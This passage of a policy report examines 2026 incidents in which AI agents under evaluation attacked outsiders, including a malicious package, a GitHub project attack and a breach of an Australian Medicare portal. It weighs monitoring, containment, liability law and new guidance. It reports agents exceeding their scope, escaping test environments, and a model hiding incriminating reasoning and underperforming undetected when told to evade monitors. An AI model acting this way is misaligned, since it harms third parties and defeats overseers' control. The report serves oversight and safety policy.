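Live monitoring reduces realism the least because the agent's environment can stay the same. It would have helped in AISI's July test, where the out-of-scope actions began three days before anyone at AISI noticed. But even a quick human response may be too slow. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published in one of Anthropic's tests was online for only about an hour, and 15 systems installed it.

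A monitor therefore has to block actions that are hard to undo first and let a person decide afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* reports that Anthropic suspended its external hacking tests for about a month and added safeguards before restarting them. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the safeguards include a system that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or obtains internet access, and responds immediately.

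OpenAI now monitors all internal work in which its Astra models use tools, and the system alerts people who can stop the work. They may not stop it, though. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. If a test is meant to be offline, any outside connection could end the run automatically, and staff could discuss afterwards whether the connection was harmless.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately perform badly without being detected. These adversarial tests do not show that the model does this without being instructed to, but evaluators would be wise to watch an agent's actions and network traffic as well.

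After the July incident, AISI said that staff would have to justify internet access and that it would check that agents could solve its exercises by the intended route. Its later runs on Zero Energy, with the internet off, fit this more cautious approach. On 1 October 2026, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

In those runs, a configuration error inside the range also gave the models access to protected internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. The error distorted the test but did not endanger outsiders, because the range had no connection to the internet. If the same kind of error had occurred at a boundary with the internet, a second barrier or a monitor would have had to catch it. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test separately what agents can do from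 outside the network and from inside it.

An evaluator who stops a run early does not see what the agent would have done next. But the evaluator can save the record and continue the run in a simulation, as Anthropic and AISI did with the attack on the GitHub project. The agent may behave differently in the simulation, but the project's maintainer is no longer involved.

### One question, from the most enclosed test to the least

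Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new agent, when it gets stuck on a hacking exercise, will try to put malicious code into a stranger's software project. The developer will give the agent internet access without additional blocking only if it tries this in fewer than 1% of runs. Several kinds of test could help answer the question.

| Setting | What it adds to the answer | Who is exposed |
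|---|---|---|
| Simulated websites and people | How often the agent tries, over hundreds of runs | Nobody |
| Closed sandbox with a working copy of a code-hosting site | Whether it still tries when the software is real | Nobody, if the sandbox holds |
| The same sandbox with recruited maintainers | How it responds when real people object | People who have agreed |
| A real project whose maintainers have agreed | Whether it still tries on a live website | The website and the project's users, if the code gets through |
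| Open internet with outgoing actions held back | Whether it looks for a stranger to attack | Outsiders, if the filter fails |
| Open internet | How strangers respond | Anyone the agent can reach |

The developer should start with the simulation. If the agent attacks in 29.2% of runs, as GPT-6 Astra did, the developer can stop testing. The simulation would have to overstate the true rate almost thirtyfold for the agent to meet the 1% limit. For Mythos 5, the simulated rate was about three times the live rate. That comparison is rough, but a more realistic test would be very unlikely to change the decision.

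A result of zero is harder to interpret. If the agent attacks in none of 100 independent runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The developer would need about 300 runs without an attack to lower that bound to 1%. Even then, the agent might have behaved well because it recognised the simulation, and more runs of the same kind would not show whether it had.

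The next step is a closed sandbox with working software, which should contain fewer signs that the test is artificial. The developer could also start some runs from saved records of real exercises, since an agent may behave differently after hours of failed attempts. If the agent now attacks, the developer can stop there. If it still does not, recruited maintainers could join and respond to the agent as they would to any other contributor.

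Using a real project would add a live website, but the evaluator would need permission from both the maintainers and GitHub, because malicious code breaks GitHub's rules. Somebody would also have to make sure that users could not download the code. This may be worth the trouble if the agent has behaved well so far but the developer suspects that it recognised the earlier tests as tests.

A developer can find out whether an agent would seek out a stranger on its own only by giving it an open connection. The developer could let the agent read real websites but intercept everything it tries to post, send or upload, and return a simulated reply. *ClawBench* used a simpler version of this on live websites, blocking the final request in each task. The filter has to be strict, since even a request to read a page can carry an attack, and a person should watch the runs in case something gets through.

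A fully open test would then mainly add the strangers' reactions. The developer does not need these to find out whether the agent would attack, because the intercepted code already shows that.

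## What do law and current standards require of evaluators?

If an evaluator gives an agent an open connection and the agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the evaluator has probably not committed a hacking offence in the United States or Britain. The victim could sue, but might struggle to recover much. Most of the rules written for such tests appeared after July 2026, and nearly all are voluntary.

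### Hacking laws and accidental break-ins

Hacking laws are written on the assumption that the hacker is a person who knows what they are doing. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who makes a computer perform a function in order to get access to a program or data, knowing at the time that the access is unauthorised.

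Authorisation is easier to settle. Under the British Act, access is unauthorised if the person neither controls access to the data nor has the consent of someone who does. The company whose database Opus 4.7 entered had not consented. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. By that test, an agent that gets in through a software flaw or with copied credentials is not authorised.

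Intent is much harder to show. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor has to prove the intent of the people who ran it. AISI's staff meant their agents to hack only a network that AISI owned. Anthropic believed its agents could not reach outside systems. Carelessness about outsiders is not enough under either statute. Both include offences of recklessly causing damage, but the American offence also requires intentional unauthorised access, and the British one requires knowledge that the act is unauthorised.

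This defence may weaken as evaluators learn more. English courts can infer that a person intended a result if the person foresaw it as virtually certain. AISI had no such foresight in July. But Mythos 5 took out-of-scope actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and at that rate 20 independent runs would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one such action. An evaluator who knew this and repeated the test unchanged would find it harder to call the result an accident, as would staff who learned that agents were already outside their sandbox and let the runs continue.

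Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work that looks for flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. An agent that breaks into a company to solve an unrelated exercise fits this description poorly. Under this policy, much depends on the prosecutor's discretion.

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. His deputy, Richard Marles, said a taskforce would look at what it means "to have gained an unauthorised access, albeit in an unintended way", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches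 Probe* (2026).

Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data also requires intent and knowledge, but courts can attribute intent to a company that tacitly permitted an offence. A corporate culture that tolerated breaking the law can count as evidence of that permission. A prosecutor would therefore not need to find a guilty employee, but would still need to prove more than the company's failure to foresee what the agent did.

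### Suing for carelessness

Negligence law fits these cases better because the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to break in. The victim must show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss that the law recognises. People can also sue British government departments for their employees' negligence, so being part of the government does not in itself protect AISI.

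In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A person is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden, B, is less than P × L, the probability of the harm times its size. In the invented example from the discussion of costs, live monitoring costs $500 per run and reduces the expected harm by $9,000, so omitting it would be negligent by a wide margin.

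AISI described testing with an open connection and the classifiers off as common practice. That helps its case but may not protect it from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two tugs that lost their barges in a storm argued that most tugs carried no working radio. The court still held them liable because a whole industry can lag behind what is prudent. English courts give accepted professional practice more weight, but they can reject a practice that has no logical basis.

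The larger obstacle is that English courts generally do not compensate for purely financial loss caused by a careless stranger, and American courts have a similar rule with exceptions. A maintainer who loses an afternoon to a malicious pull request, or a company that pays consultants to search its logs, may therefore recover nothing. The CFAA does let victims sue for the cost of investigating a breach and restoring data once their losses reach $5,000 in a year, but they have to prove intentional access, and the statute rules out claims for negligently designed software.

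The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers destroyed data. But only individuals can claim under it, not companies, and the product must be on the market, so the directive does not cover harm from a research prototype that the developer never released.

Platforms have a simpler claim, because their users agree to terms of service. According to UK AISI, GitHub confirmed that the agents' activity broke its terms. When an agent opens an account, who has agreed to those terms may be unclear, but most American states have adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. GitHub could close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. The maintainer is not a party to GitHub's contract with the evaluator and normally could not enforce it.

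Neither AISI's incident report nor Irregular's account of its own failure mentions a payment to anyone affected. Irregular says it is continuing to address any impact.

### The EU's rules on testing in the real world

The EU AI Act contains detailed rules on testing AI among the public. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Articles 60 and 61 set the conditions for such testing outside the special schemes that regulators run.

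Under Article 60, a developer must send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan normally counts as approved. The developer must register the test, have qualified people oversee it and finish within six months, with one possible extension of up to six more. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. It must report any serious incident and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test. It is also liable for any damage under ordinary EU and national law.

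Article 61 requires participants to give informed consent before the test. They must first be told its purpose and expected length, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to withdraw or ask for a decision to be reversed. They also receive a dated copy of their consent.

These conditions would almost certainly not have applied to AISI's July test, even if it had taken place in the EU. Article 60 covers systems that the Act lists as high-risk, such as AI used in recruitment, education, credit decisions or policing, and a general-purpose hacking agent is not on the list. If the conditions had applied, the test would have failed most of them. The people its agents contacted had not consented, and nobody can reverse an attempt to deceive someone.

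The Act's definitions narrow the rules further. Real-world testing means a trial of a system for its intended purpose, partly to check that it complies with the Act. Running an agent without its usual filters to find the limit of its hacking ability fits that definition poorly. A "subject" is a person who takes part in the test, which excludes companies and arguably anyone an agent attacks uninvited, much as American research rules do. If a hacking test falls outside the definition of real-world testing, Article 2(8) probably exempts it altogether, and an agent that can attack strangers would then face looser rules than a recruitment tool tested on willing applicants.

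The amendments of 2026 do not close this gap. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported that they took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Articles 60 and 61 are in a separate chapter, which began to apply on 2 August 2026 under the original timetable. When the European Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, it also sought to extend Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, but even that extension would not cover hacking agents.

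### Eighty-four days in Australia

The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian website was researching public spending on medicine, and ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament on 23 November, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. There it found a flaw that let it run instructions on the server without an account. It read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials.

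OpenAI told a parliamentary hearing that the breach happened during the evaluation of an unreleased model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes the task as part of an internal capability evaluation. The task was not a hacking exercise, and Marles called it "a benign task". An evaluator who took special precautions only in hacking tests would therefore not have taken them here.

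| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 85 |
| 15 September | It confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 89 |
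| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
| 24 September | The Australian public learns of it | 98 |

Nobody noticed the breach for the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew of a way into a government server for 30 days before the server's owner did. Anyone else who found the flaw in the meantime could have used it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting those affected, but had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered.

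The government also lost time because OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for public tip-offs, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. A call to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, might have saved several days. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that in Britain, AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered its own incident.

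Existing reporting laws deal badly with this situation. They mostly put the duty to report on the organisation whose data was accessed. The EU's data protection law, for instance, gives that organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach of personal data. The 72 hours never begin if the organisation doesn't know about the breach, and the Medicare files apparently contained no personal data. California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. However, its definition of such incidents mostly concerns death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that exposes some statistics would probably not qualify.

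The breach was one of several. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five Australian government websites. It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which agents did things nobody intended. It also said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for further cases. Most of that money goes on looking for incidents long after they happened.

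### Inquiries in Australia and the United States

The Australian parliament set up a joint committee on AI in August, before it knew of the breach. On 12 October the committee sent the prime minister its early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

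Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". At the start of December, the government was preparing AI safety legislation for 2027. In October, it had still been reviewing whether the breach broke existing law and considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome a reporting requirement, and Anthropic said it would notify the authorities within days even without one.

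The American inquiries are less transparent. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The official's confirmation did not reveal any findings.

To use its general power over unfair practices, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Outsiders affected by agent tests could hardly have avoided the risk, since they did not know about the tests. But the FTC would have more difficulty showing substantial injury to consumers when the victims are mostly companies and volunteers.

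Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. A Senate inquiry can make documents and testimony public, but it cannot fine a company or compensate anyone.

### New guidance for people who run tests

As of July 2026, official guidance on capability elicitation did not address the problem. That month, NAAIMES, an international network of ten government members including Australia, Britain, the EU and the United States, completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, adjust prompts until a model shows its best performance, and record each change. It warns that poor elicitation can underestimate a model or fit the test too closely.

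But the document does not cover tests of agents, red-team tests (in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses) or open-world evaluations. It was public by 24 July, one day before AISI's agents began attacking outsiders. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further work that focuses particularly on agents.

Later guidance is more relevant. On 16 October the US standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of agents. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order requires federal agencies to use that term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. On 12 November ASD published *Securing AI testing environments*, mainly for the leaders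 who authorise tests of hacking skill.

Both sets of guidance assume that agents will not stay in scope by themselves. ASD warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and the replays of Mythos 5's attacks support that warning. ASD also advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, issue credentials that expire quickly, and test whether operators can stop a run. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes the American agencies as telling operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

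#### Internet access

The organisations mostly agree that agents should not have open internet access by default, but they differ on exceptions. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to letting agents connect only to the service that runs the model, and to verifying this restriction before each evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

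AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, but its incident report does not define a sufficient justification. Anthropic's condition is easier to check because a tester can simulate an attack and see whether the monitor stops it. The American agencies recommend a strict list of permitted destinations, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, on computers it has cut off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape. Anthropic similarly asks testers to let the model try to escape, ideally inside a second sandbox, before the real evaluation begins, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the American agencies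 recommend using AI for such trials only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

Irregular makes the strongest case for exceptions. Like AISI, it argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it plans a white paper on how to provide that access safely. It also wants to recheck the names of invented companies before each run.

#### What counts as an incident?

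The American agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. AISI's agents did not break any explicit prohibition when they attacked outsiders, but their attacks would still count because the definition includes implicit limits. The agencies also ask organisations to share information about near misses, which could help other evaluators fix a fault before it affects outsiders.

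The definition excludes actions that result from a hidden command planted by an adversary, because it counts them as instructed. Some of AISI's agents followed directions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. That earlier agent was arguably either an adversary or part of the same failure, and an organisation that wanted to report fewer incidents could call it an adversary.

Not all of this guidance would cover the Medicare breach. Anthropic's practices cover cyber evaluations, and ASD's are for organisations that assess hacking skill or use AI in cyber defence. The Medicare agent was answering questions about medical spending, so it falls outside both. The American practices apply to agents working on long tasks with little supervision, whatever the subject of the test. That seems the better approach, since the Medicare agent was not supposed to hack anything.

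### Which rules are binding?

| Rule or guidance | Who it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US and British hacking laws | Everyone | Binding, but require intent |
| Negligence law | Everyone who owes a duty of care | Binding, but many losses do not count |
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Developers testing certain high-risk systems | Binding, but unlikely to cover hacking agents |
| The network's guidance, July 2026 | Outside evaluators | Voluntary, and excludes agents |
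| AISI's rule on internet access, August 2026 | AISI's own staff | Internal policy |
| Anthropic's practices, 31 August 2026 | Outside testers of its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards | A commitment to Anthropic |
| American agencies' practices, 16 October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate agents | Voluntary |
| ASD's guidance, 12 November 2026 | Organisations that test hacking skill | Voluntary |
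| OpenAI's and Irregular's promises | Each company itself | Self-imposed |

UK AISI also published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October. The paper sets out the practices AISI considers most urgent and how it will develop them with industry, so it is closer to a work plan than a finished standard. AISI's guidance is not binding, as Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* notes.

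Anthropic's practices may have more effect in practice than the government guidance, because the company can refuse to supply models to testers who ignore those practices. But Anthropic can change its terms, and outsiders normally have no right to enforce a promise made to Anthropic.

A judge does not have to treat voluntary guidance as the legal standard of care, but it would help a victim show that the recommended precautions were known and affordable. Before July, an evaluator could argue that nobody had told it to expect an agent to attack strangers. An evaluator that now runs a hacking agent on an open connection without live monitoring is ignoring advice from several governments and from AI companies.

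### Who should approve a risky test?

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, defended the present system after the July incident. He told The Indian Express that identifying new behaviour was "exactly what AISI was set up to do", and that Britain needed a leading organisation to test AI. He is right that a ban on hacking tests would leave governments dependent on what developers tell them. He also said that AISI had caught the behaviour and stopped it quickly, but the agents had by then been acting against outsiders for three days.

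Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, put more emphasis on prevention. He said that "relying on detection alone after the fact" would not be enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. He called for strong safeguards from the outset and real-time oversight. This is compatible with Narayan's position, because AISI can continue testing with better containment, as its later runs on an offline cyber range showed.

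The sharper disagreement is over who decides whether a test goes ahead. OpenAI reviews safety at each stage of development, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees some of those reviews. The American agencies want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a run starts, and recommend that independent auditors assess the controls. In both cases, the organisation that benefits from the test makes the final decision. The Australian committee's proposal to place independent experts inside the companies would make problems harder to hide, but the experts' job would be to report, and Xinhua's account mentions no power to stop a test.

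Britain may eventually require AI testing before release by law. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan did not rule out legislation to do so. A law that required tests without governing how evaluators run them would lead to more tests and, at the same rate of failure, more third parties affected.

British ministers also have limited leverage, because AISI sees models before release under voluntary agreements. A developer that found British conditions too strict could take its models to a less demanding evaluator. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. But Narayan announced in October that AISI was testing the latest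 generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Outside scrutiny after an incident is slow too. AISI said in August that it intended METR to carry out an independent review, but the two had not yet agreed on its scope. AISI's list of publications up to 26 October includes its staff's investigation into why Mythos 5 attacked, but no review by METR. Even a thorough review would come too late to protect the people a test affected.

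Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to test a model before release, so it could not wait if a regulator took the 30 days that Article 60 allows to approve each plan. The regulator could instead approve a test environment in advance and require a new decision only if the evaluator allowed internet access, removed the monitor or introduced a much more capable model. Sealed tests would then need no separate approval, provided somebody had checked that the environment was sealed. AISI has the expertise to check other evaluators' environments, but somebody else would have to check AISI's.
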